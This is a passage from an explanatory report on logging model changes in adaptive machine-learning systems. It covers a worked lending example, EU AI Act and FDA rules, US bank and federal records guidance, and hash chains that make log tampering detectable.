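# Audit logs of model changes in adaptive learning systems

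## What a model transition is and what a log of it records

An adaptive learning system is software that keeps changing after it is deployed. It relies on a model trained on data, which may score loan applications, read X-rays or rank videos. A model transition is a change in which model, parameters or configuration produces the system's outputs. It happens when someone retrains the model, replaces it, or lets it adjust itself to new data. A transition log records these changes in time order, along with what triggered each one, the evidence for it and who approved it. Engineers use these logs to trace faults, while auditors and regulators want them so they can judge afterwards whether a change was justified.

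An imaginary lender uses a scoring model to decide on personal loans. In March, an alarm goes off because borrowers are falling behind on payments more often than the model predicted. This is drift, a change over time in the data or in the model's performance on the data. Staff retrain the model, test the result and put it into service in mid-April. A week later, the system rejects an applicant, who complains. The complaint reaches a reviewer in October.

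By then the lender may have changed models again. The reviewer needs to know which model scored the application, so that she can rerun the application and check whether the earlier model would also have refused it. She also needs to know whether the alarm was real, what else the lender could have done about it, how the new model performed in tests and for whom, and who approved it. The refusal letter contains none of this information, and a file of model parameters contains almost none. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes the general problem. When a system reconfigures itself, its settings change over time, and the operator cannot tell which setting produced a given output without a log of the changes.

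### Locked systems, adaptive systems and kinds of transition

An adaptive system is the opposite of a locked one. The usual definition of a locked algorithm comes from *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not change it. Examples are look-up tables and complicated classifiers with fixed parameters. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, which the FDA divides into two stages, learning and update. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change, for instance from cases newly added to its training data. The update happens when the new version goes into use. Only the update changes the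 results people receive, so a reviewer must know when it happened.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the agency, 2026) notes that a locked model can lose accuracy as the patients and equipment around it change. It reserves the word "adaptive" for models that change in distinct steps, and treats these as a middle ground between locked models and models that learn from every new sample. The wider sense of 2019 covers both models that change in steps and those that learn continuously, and it suits this report better because both need logs. Regulators must decide whether to authorise only the version that the maker submitted or a system that may go on learning, a choice that *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls "the update problem". The first option gives up much of the benefit of learning,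 while under the second the system can develop risks after approval.

There are three kinds of model transition. A version change replaces one fixed model with another, as the lender did. Burgon and colleagues list the usual reasons for a version change: a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large amount of new training data, or a technical advance. A state switch moves the system between models or modes that are already available, for example to a small, fast fallback model when traffic is heavy. A continuous update changes the parameters in a stream of small steps, with no natural boundary between versions.

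Version changes are easy to log when each name refers to only one model, but one name often covers several. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat", under which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers a language model to programmers, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who logged only that name would have recorded no transitions. The paper therefore distinguishes a family identifier, which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchangeable model. The safest snapshot identifier is a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's files. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels deployments this way.

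Changes outside the model's weights also matter. Abraham and Bucknall list standing instructions, safety filters, retrieval settings and the rules that route requests between models. For the lender, a similar setting is the score below which it refuses a loan. Moving that threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model file, so the change belongs in the log.

### Drawing a line through a continuous update

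Recommendation systems show why continuous updates are hard to log. *CS3* (2026) describes a common industry arrangement in which the system shows items to users, waits for their reactions, trains on these in real time and periodically copies the new parameters to the servers that answer requests. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Its models take up several terabytes, too much to copy in full each time, so every few minutes the training servers send only the entries for users and items that have changed since the last transfer. The weights of the neural network itself change more slowly, and the training servers send them less often. The model in service therefore combines parts that were last updated at different times.

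With a transfer every five minutes, such a system would produce 288 log entries a day, more than anyone could review, and each would record the same reason, that new data had arrived. The log therefore needs an artificial boundary between transitions. Monolith's daily backup can provide one, since it saves a full copy of the training servers for recovery after a crash. An operator can give each daily copy an identifier, test it, and log the difference between Monday's copy and Tuesday's as one transition.

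Daily copies do not record the model's states between saves. A reviewer investigating a complaint about Tuesday afternoon can run the disputed input through the copies saved before and after it. If both give the same answer, the model in between probably did too, but if they differ, the reviewer cannot recover the exact model unless the operator also kept the transfers in order and can replay them. The daily copy also only approximates the model that users interacted with, because it comes from the training servers and the serving servers lag behind them.

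Boundaries can also be based on changes in the model's behavior instead of time. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers update their documentation whenever a model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts have changed by more than a set amount, and a log could open a new entry at the same point. Other systems already produce distinct versions. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, which describes how the company trains its coding model on user interactions, reports a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, every five hours. A log can handle the resulting pace of about five version changes a day, though that would be a lot for a committee to review.

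### The switching loop

State switches have a sharp boundary, but one test run can contain hundreds of them, and no person decides on any single one. Engineers commonly build such systems around a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) with a shared store of knowledge. *Towards Self-Adaptive Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Through QoS-Aware Model Switching* (Kulkarni, Marda and Vaidhyanathan, 2023) uses this loop in AdaMLS, which finds objects in images and can choose among five models. The smallest model takes 45 milliseconds per image, while the largest is more accurate but takes 766. Beforehand, AdaMLS runs all five on the same test images, groups the images by processing time, and computes the range in which each model's speed and confidence will probably fall for each group. It uses these ranges as its switching rules.

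During monitoring, the system averages its last 50 results and records the rate of incoming requests, the queue and the model in use. These measurements provide the data for a log entry.

The analysis step finds the group of test images that the recent results most resemble and uses it to look up the load the current model can handle. For instance, a model that needs between 0.04 and 0.05 seconds per image can handle 20 to 25 images a second. If the actual load, including the backlog, falls outside that range, the system waits a quarter of a second and then calls the planner. At this point the log entry gets its trigger field, which contains the measured load and the limits it crossed.

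In the planning step, AdaMLS lists the models fast enough for the load and picks the one with the highest worst-case confidence. That list belongs in the log's field for candidates considered, even when AdaMLS keeps its current model, which it also does when no model qualifies. The execution step provides the old model, the new model and the exact time of the switch. Switching takes less than a hundredth of a second because the system keeps all the models in memory.

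In a test with 25,000 requests, AdaMLS switched models 308 times, about once every 80 requests, while a simple rule with fixed traffic thresholds switched 49 times. AdaMLS responded faster, averaging 0.47 seconds against 1.94, with almost the same confidence. A high number of switches is therefore not evidence of a fault, and a reviewer needs the trigger values to tell useful switches from unnecessary ones.

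Nobody approves 308 switches one by one, but a person can approve the rule that governs them, and each log entry can then cite the version of the rule in force. AdaMLS periodically recomputes its ranges, which can change the rule, so the log should also record each new version in its own entry.

These fields are lost unless someone stores them as they arise. *SWITCH* (Marda, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan, 2024) presents a public test system for such strategies. The system records the time, the current model's name and the processing time for every image. A program switches models by overwriting a small file with the new model's name. The image records show when the switch happened, to the nearest request, but the file holds neither the previous model's name nor the reason for the switch.

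### A complete entry

The lender's change is slower and involves people, so its log entry contains more information. The invented example below uses AUC to measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. AUC is the probability that the model rates a random borrower who fell into arrears as riskier than a random borrower who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Field | Entry | Question for the reviewer |
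|---|---|---|
| Old model | credit-score 3.2, fingerprint 9f41… | What was in force before? |
| New model | credit-score 4.0, fingerprint c07b… | What scored applications afterwards? |
| Time | Approval 9 April 2026; live 14 April 2026, 06:00 UTC | Did a given refusal come before or after the change? |
| Trigger and measured value | Arrears within 90 days: 4.0% predicted, 5.8% observed, on 12,400 loans from September to November 2025. Alarm threshold: a gap of 1.5 points. Alarm on 2 March 2026 | Was there a real problem? |
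| Candidates considered | Keep 3.2; recalibrate 3.2; retrain (4.0) | Would a smaller change have been enough? |
| Test results, overall | AUC on the same 4,000 held-out loans: 3.2 0.71; recalibrated 3.2 0.71; 4.0 0.75. AUC of 3.2 at its own launch: 0.76. Standard set in January: a gain of at least 0.02 | Was the new model better, by a standard that predates the test? |
| Test results, by group | Group A (3,100 loans): 0.72 to 0.76. Group B (900 loans): 0.69 to 0.70. Standard: neither group loses more than 0.01 | Better for whom? |
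| Approver | Head of credit risk, for the model risk committee | Who answers for it, and did that person have the authority? |
| Reason | Arrears rose mostly among borrowers with irregular income; recalibration corrects the overall level but still ranks them as too safe | Why this remedy for this trigger? |
| Scope | Online applications for personal loans; refusal threshold unchanged | Did the change apply to this applicant? |
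| Rollback plan | 3.2 stays loaded for 90 days; the duty risk officer can restore it | Could the lender have undone it, and who could have ordered that? |

A change counts as warranted if its stated trigger was real, the replacement was better by a standard set beforehand, and someone with the authority approved it. A reviewer can check each condition from the log's fields, though some conditions take more reading than others.

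Version 3.2 scored 0.76 overall when it was new and version 4.0 scores 0.75, but these scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different loans. Burgon and colleagues separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new data with two subtractions. They define learning as the new model's score minus the old model's score on the same current data, here 0.75 − 0.71 = 0.04. They define potential as the old model's score on its own earlier data minus its score on the current data, here 0.76 − 0.71 = 0.05. The apparent change is learning minus potential, or −0.01, even though the model improved, because the task got harder. In one of their toy examples, a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with zero learning because the test data became easier. If a log entry omits the old model's score on the new data, a reviewer can't tell these cases apart.

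The list of candidates gives her grounds to challenge the lender's choice. The alarm concerned the level of predicted risk, so recalibration, which brings predicted risks back into line with observed rates without rebuilding the model, would have stopped it. The lender made a larger change. Its stated reason may be a good one, but she can see that the lender needed a reason only because the list includes the option it rejected.

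The figures for group B are imprecise. If group B has the overall arrears rate, its 900 loans include only about 52 borrowers in arrears, which gives each AUC a sampling error of roughly 0.04. Testing both models on the same loans reduces the error in the comparison, but probably not enough to detect a loss of 0.01. The entry formally meets its standard, but because it reports the group sizes, the reviewer can see that this is weak evidence about group B.

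### The transition log beside other records

This entry doesn't mention individual applicants. A decision log records individual inputs and outputs, ideally with the model version that produced each output. The reviewer finds the April refusal in the decision log, reads the fingerprint c07b beside it, and looks up that fingerprint in the transition log. Without the tag, she must match the refusal to a model by time, which works only if the lender runs one model at a time.

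Some organisations do build the connection. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn prototypes into working systems, describes audit trails that link each output to its inputs and to the pipeline's configuration. It also reports that privacy and security requirements sometimes rule out these trails, and teams then rely on weaker signals such as user feedback. According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance and traceability for language models, developers of machine-learning software put the most logging statements into the training phase and the fewest into deployment, even though both of the reviewer's logs have to come from deployment.

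Neither log shows why the model gave a particular score. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes explainability (how people can interpret a model's decisions) from traceability (whether they can reconstruct what the pipeline did with its data). The reviewer may establish exactly how version 4.0 came into service and still not know why it rated this applicant a poor risk.

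A model card is a short, standard, one-off description of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A card for version 4.0 would probably include its AUC for both groups, but would not normally show that the lender considered recalibrating 3.2, or who approved the change. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) object that model cards rely on the assumption that performance measured at one time can support general conclusions about a system. They give the counterexample of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot made of many models that depend on each other and on user feedback. They argue that a card for each component would give designers nothing they could act on.

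### From changelog to audit trail

A year earlier, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a document meant to change along with the system it describes. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, and they argue that any deployed model resembles a reinforcement learning system once its owners retrain it on data gathered during use. A Reward Report has six sections, which cover the system's basic details, goals, place among institutions, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The maintenance section sets a timetable for revisiting the report and lists the events that should prompt an earlier revision, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. It also includes a changelog that records what changed, when, and why, in light of earlier reports. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference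 between Reward Reports and other forms of documentation.

They gave three reasons why a series of model cards would not do the same job. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm, and separate cards do not prompt anyone to reflect on that. Cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method and what evidence would change their minds. Finally, a programming interface can stay the same while the model behind it changes, as later happened with "deepseek-chat".

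A Reward Report is still prose that people write at intervals. Mehta and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original proposal, conceded that a Reward Report does not track a system's performance on key metrics over time.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes keeping the record as events that software logs as they happen, rather than as documents. In its motivating example, which is close to the lender's case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint comes months later, and the facts about versions, settings and approvals are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The proposal addresses language models, but little in it depends on them.

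Its technical events cover development (FineTuneStart, Evaluation, CheckpointSaved), deployment (DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged, ServingConfigChanged) and operation (DriftDetected, GuardrailTriggered, IncidentOpened). All events share a core schema: an event number, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, and an optional signature. Each entry also has two fingerprints that link it to the previous entry, so that later edits can be detected. In this format, the lender's table becomes a series of events: DriftDetected on 2 March, then training and evaluation, an approval on 9 April and DeploymentCompleted on 14 April. The reviewer reconstructs this sequence by filtering on the identifiers. The recalibrated version 3.2 would appear only if its evaluation had also been logged.

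The log records human decisions as separate entries. An Approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the standard controls, within limits of time or scope. An Attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each entry includes its owner, rationale and scope, and any constraints and supporting documents. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a profile for high-risk uses could require an Approval before any DeploymentCompleted, which software can check by comparing the two entries.

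Separate entries also make exceptions easier to follow up. Suppose the lender's policy required at least 100 borrowers in arrears in every group it tests. Group B, with 52, would have fallen short, and the committee could have gone ahead only under a waiver, perhaps for ninety days. In October the reviewer could look up the waiver's expiry date and see whether anyone had provided more data.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that the scheme can work, and they leave how auditors and developers would use it in practice to future research. They acknowledge that this kind of trail establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another. The lender's log would put the alarm on 2 March and the new model in April. The entries could look exactly the same if the staff had been planning version 4.0 since the previous autumn and the alarm merely gave them an occasion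 to introduce it, so the reviewer would have to ask them why they changed the model.

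## What laws and standards require to be recorded

No single one of the main EU and US texts on automated systems requires a log entry as complete as the lender's. For lending, the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A company's duties under the Act for a model transition depend largely on whether it planned the change in advance, and the FDA's scheme for medical devices works similarly. US bank regulators rely on non-binding guidance, and US federal agencies fall under a records law decades older than the systems it now covers.

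### The AI Act's logging duty

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Other duties fall on the deployer, which uses the system. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a "substantial modification", which is a defined term. They must also cover events relevant to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the deployer's monitoring of it in daily use.

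Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits the model version. Rules for automated vehicles name particular switching events that the vehicle must record, but Article 12 has no list for credit scoring. A lender could therefore log every refusal with its score and time, leave out the model's fingerprint, and claim to comply. Under the Act, providers must work out for themselves that such a log would be a poor way to spot a substantial modification.

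A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests recording the model's version and configuration parameters, among other fields. In an example about a face-recognition system that records staff attendance, the guide adds any software or hardware update that may affect the system's behaviour. These fields would let a reviewer establish that a change took place. The guide also suggests recording a justification for decisions to promote or hire someone, but this would not explain why a model was replaced.

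### When a change is a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantial modification makes the system legally new, so it needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider makes the change, that party becomes the provider.

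If the lender had included the alarm threshold and test standards from its log entry in the initial assessment, along with a plan to retrain on the same kinds of data, the move from version 3.2 to 4.0 would be a planned change. Without such a plan, the lender would have to decide whether the retraining affected compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirements. The test results in its log would be the main evidence either way.

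According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, when a system keeps learning in use, changes to its algorithm and performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Article 43(4) of the Act also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes. Without this exemption, a recommendation system with a transfer every five minutes would need repeated new assessments. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reads the exemption as covering only changes that stay within the bounds of the original risk assessment.

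Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Most of its examples concern changes that an ordinary company might make without noticing a legal question. In one, a retailer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups. In another, the retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, with no new code or data. In a third, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr treats the legal position in all three as unclear. It depends partly on what the initial assessment anticipated, so providers can choose strategically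 how broadly to write that assessment.

With a broad plan, fewer changes trigger a new assessment, so people outside the company look at changes less often. A reviewer would then depend more on the company's own log entries, and would need the plan itself to judge whether a particular retraining fell within it.

A hospital example in the same paper shows how careful logging of each system can still miss the cause of a fault. System A estimates the risk of surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alarm thresholds by the risk class that A assigned. A's provider recalibrates it on newer patients under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk classes C now receives differ in meaning from those used to validate it, so its alarms may get worse even though C has not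 changed. C's log would contain no transition. To trace the fault, the hospital would have to record in C's log which version of A was supplying its inputs.

The European Commission's text of *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr described in June 2026 as forthcoming. He proposes that the guidelines treat a significant effect on bias, robustness or interpretability as a sign that a change affects compliance. He also proposes a typology of changes covering the model, the system around it, its safeguards, and organisational arrangements such as human oversight. Most technical logs do not record organisational changes. If the lender stopped having staff check borderline refusals, for example, the decision process would change considerably, but version 4.0 would keep the same fingerprint.

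A good record of changes can also make a new assessment cheaper. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. To use that allowance, the provider must be able to show what changed and what did not.

### When the duties begin and how long the logs last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, delayed the Act's high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. The Act as adopted in 2024 had set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to the Future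 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Summaries written before July 2026 may still give the old dates or describe the delay as a proposal.

The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. They therefore apply to Article 12, which is in Section 2, and to the retention duties in Articles 19 and 26, which are in Section 3.

The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the relevant date, until the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The lender's version 4.0 went live in April 2026, so the lender could use it after December 2027 without any logging duty under the Act until it changed the design significantly. Without a log of model transitions, an authority would struggle to determine whether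 it had done so.

Once the duties apply, Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for this kind of review. If the lender kept its logs for only six months, it could delete the alarm of 2 March on 2 September, a month before the complaint reached the reviewer. It could delete the record of the refusal around 21 October.

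Financial institutions under EU governance rules must instead keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires, so a bank may have to keep them longer. No equivalent rule applies to the retailer ranking job applicants. The duty covers only logs the system generates automatically, which would include the drift alarm but probably not the committee's discussion of it.

Some of what the logs omit belongs in the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires the provider to keep available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. Annex IV requires this documentation to include relevant changes over the system's lifecycle, the rationale for key design choices, and accuracy for specific groups of people. It does not require an entry for each transition that gives its trigger, the options the provider rejected, and each group's results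 before and after. The lender might therefore replace group B's earlier 0.69 with 0.70 when it updates its documentation.

Measuring results by group can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The amending regulation allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, to detect and correct bias, when other data would not be sufficient. It extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems but states that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias. Among other conditions, the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later reviewer therefore cannot rerun the comparison on the original data and has to rely on whatever group results the company recorded at the time.

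Affected people have no right to inspect the logs. Article 86 gives people subject to certain significant decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The refused applicant could learn that a score counted heavily against her without learning that the model was a week old. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, have broader access. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

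### The two logging standards

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the amending regulation, lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Two of these standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems generally, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and also covers transparency and human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical basis, while the European one maps it onto the AI Act. A provider that follows the European standard would then be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

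National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft of the international text between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By 5 June 2026, according to Smith, the text had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had reached enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote on a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, now uses the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the usual form for a published standard, but still marks the European version as a final draft. The international text therefore seems to be finished or nearly finished, but not yet adopted in Europe.

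VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German engineering association's clause-by-clause summary of the December 2025 draft, lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and human intervention. Entries should contain times, component identifiers and details of errors, including failed operations, retries and fallback mechanisms. Such entries would capture a state switch that follows a failure, such as a move to a backup model after the main one crashes. It is less clear whether they would capture AdaMLS changing models because traffic had risen, since nothing had failed.

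Version changes fit the list less well. The draft calls for log entries linked to design decisions, data flows and governance controls. These entries could include an approval or a reason for the change, but VDE's summary does not list approvals, reasons or results by group as required content. The draft imposes no fixed schema, and an annex gives a sample data structure that companies can adapt. Two compliant providers could therefore record the same kind of retraining at very different levels of detail.

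The draft treats access to logs as a security matter. Third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. A third party that is refused access would need a legal right from another source to obtain them.

According to VDE, the draft standard prEN 18229-1 includes requirements on using risk management to choose which events to log, on monitoring by providers and deployers, and on the instructions for use. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. This would help the lender's reviewer, who needs to know whether arrears rose because the model had deteriorated or because the borrowers were different.

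### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker can skip this review if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers the change, provided the maker follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. These plans grew out of the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed letting makers of medical software describe future changes when they first applied for authorisation. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

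The plan has three parts. One, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes, such as retraining a model that reads chest X-rays so that it also works with a new make of scanner. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every device will receive the same updates.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect and separate training and test data, what will prompt retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and how the maker will release it and inform users. The acceptance criteria can be statistical rules, such as a maximum tolerated loss of accuracy. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and addresses the cumulative effect of several changes.

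The maker records each change in its quality system, which FDA inspectors can examine, instead of submitting it for a new review. If a candidate version fails its tests, under the guidance the maker should record the failure and not release the version. The AI Act has no such explicit provision. A record of failures would be useful to a reviewer because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence that a version works than a pass after nine other versions failed on the same test data.

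The plan gives much of the reason for a change in advance, because it specifies the permitted change and the conditions that prompt it. The maker's record must then show that those conditions arose. The guidance recommends tests across relevant patient groups, and the maker must carry out any such tests included in an authorised plan. The guidance also recommends labelling that describes the plan and updates to users. The scheme gives patients no right to see the maker's internal record, and a doctor reading the label would learn of an update but would not see the full test results behind it.

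### US bank guidance

For fifteen years, US banks managed the risk of relying on models by following SR 11-7, a 2011 document. It called for an inventory showing when the bank had last updated each model, who was responsible for it, and any exceptions to policy. It also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, and for validation of material changes by people independent enough to challenge them. A bank that did all this would already have recorded much of what is in the lender's entry, but not necessarily the results by group, which SR 11-7 did not mention.

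The bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, like the old one, is supervisory guidance. Under rules the regulators adopted in 2021, such guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The new text therefore creates no enforceable duty to record the reason for a model change or its results by group, and it gives customers no right of access. It applies only to institutions that the bank regulators supervise, which excludes many online lenders.

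Other US law covers part of the gap. Lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and fair-lending law prohibits discrimination whichever version of a model produced it. But the reasons concern the applicant's circumstances, such as irregular income, so a lender can state them accurately without mentioning a recent change to the model.

### What US federal agencies may destroy

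When a federal agency uses a scoring system, the Federal Records Act determines what it must keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the platform's material becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, for instance whether staff relied on it in a decision, circulated it, or brought it into the agency's own systems.

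Algorithms, models and code written by or for an agency are likely to be records. Copies of agency records used for training are also likely to be records, along with audit trails that the agency captures and uses for official business such as investigations. Commercial software becomes a record if the agency modifies it so much that the code is unique. If an employee turns on a chatbot's history only to help her remember things, the history is probably a personal file, which she may delete.

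An agency can destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. It can quickly dispose of transitory records, once it no longer needs them, and intermediary records, once it has created the later record they served to produce. An agency might treat test results for a rejected candidate, or even a superseded model, as intermediary records because they were steps towards the version now in use. If it destroyed them, nobody could later run a disputed case through the old model or check whether the rejected candidate had been better.

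The guidance does not require results by group or specify what to record about a model change. But the Act it interprets requires agencies to make and keep adequate documentation of their decisions, and to protect the rights of people affected by them. Replacing a model that ranks benefit claims for investigation is plausibly such a decision, so an agency would struggle to defend a file that gave no reason for it. Members of the public can also request a transition log under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to its exemptions, a route the lender's customers lack.

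That route works only if the agency has the log. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that is only stored on an outside company's platform. Documentation about procuring and operating AI platforms is likely to be a record, so a vendor's notice of a new version would probably count once the agency received it. The vendor's test results and approvals might not become federal records unless the agency obtained copies, for example by requiring them in the contract.

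## What mathematics can guarantee about a log

A legal duty to keep a log does not prevent its owner from editing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that a log is an ordinary file, so anyone with access can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide what they did. Organisations usually respond by restricting access or sending the entries to a separate machine, but then a reviewer has to trust whoever controls that machine. Cryptography can let people detect edits without trusting the log's owner. With more computation, it can also tie a logged model to a particular decision.

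### Linking entries by fingerprint

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a fingerprint of fixed length. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the file, but with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that has the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS" as this value and SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256-bit fingerprints, as H.

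A toy version can be worked out by hand. The fingerprint starts at 1. Each entry is reduced to one number, which is added to the previous fingerprint. The sum is multiplied by 37, and its last three digits become the new fingerprint. The lender's entries might be the observed arrears of 5.8% (58), the new model's AUC of 0.75 (75) and the approval on 9 April (9). Suppose someone later changes the logged AUC to 0.78.

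| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrears | 37 × (1 + 58) = 2183, so 183 | 183 |
| 2. AUC | 37 × (183 + 75) = 9546, so 546 | 37 × (183 + 78) = 9657, so 657 |
| 3. Approval | 37 × (546 + 9) = 20535, so 535 | 37 × (657 + 9) = 24642, so 642 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 657 for the second entry but finds 546 in the file. If the forger replaces 546 with 657, the mismatch moves to the third entry. This example has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a different false entry that also gives 546. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes such a search hopeless.

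However, the forger can also replace 535 with 642, which makes the whole chain valid again. A computer can recompute even a long chain quickly, so a plain chain doesn't protect against an owner willing to rewrite all of it. The owner can also delete the approval. The remaining fingerprints, 183 and 546, still form a valid chain because the first two entries don't depend on the third.

Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log. This is true only if the auditor knows from another source how the log should end. Their software reports how many entries it checked, which would reveal the deletion to someone who expected three entries. They also suggest digital signatures. If the head of credit risk signs approvals with a key that only she holds, the lender cannot forge an approval without her, but it can still delete the last one.

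Once someone outside the company holds the latest fingerprint, both weaknesses disappear for everything recorded up to that point. Suppose the lender sends 535 to its regulator on 9 April. The rewritten chain ends in 642 and the shortened one in 546, so neither matches. The regulator doesn't need to see the entries until there is a dispute. Entries made on 10 April remain unprotected until the lender sends the next fingerprint, so a lender that sends one daily could still rewrite up to a day's entries. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services as an option for this purpose.

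### Merkle trees and public certificate logs

To check a chain against an old fingerprint, an auditor has to recompute the chain from its entries, which may be numerous and confidential. Public logs of website certificates avoid this. A certificate vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and a browser that accepts a false one may connect to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies logs in which certificate issuers can publicly record the certificates they issue, so that site owners can look for any they never requested.

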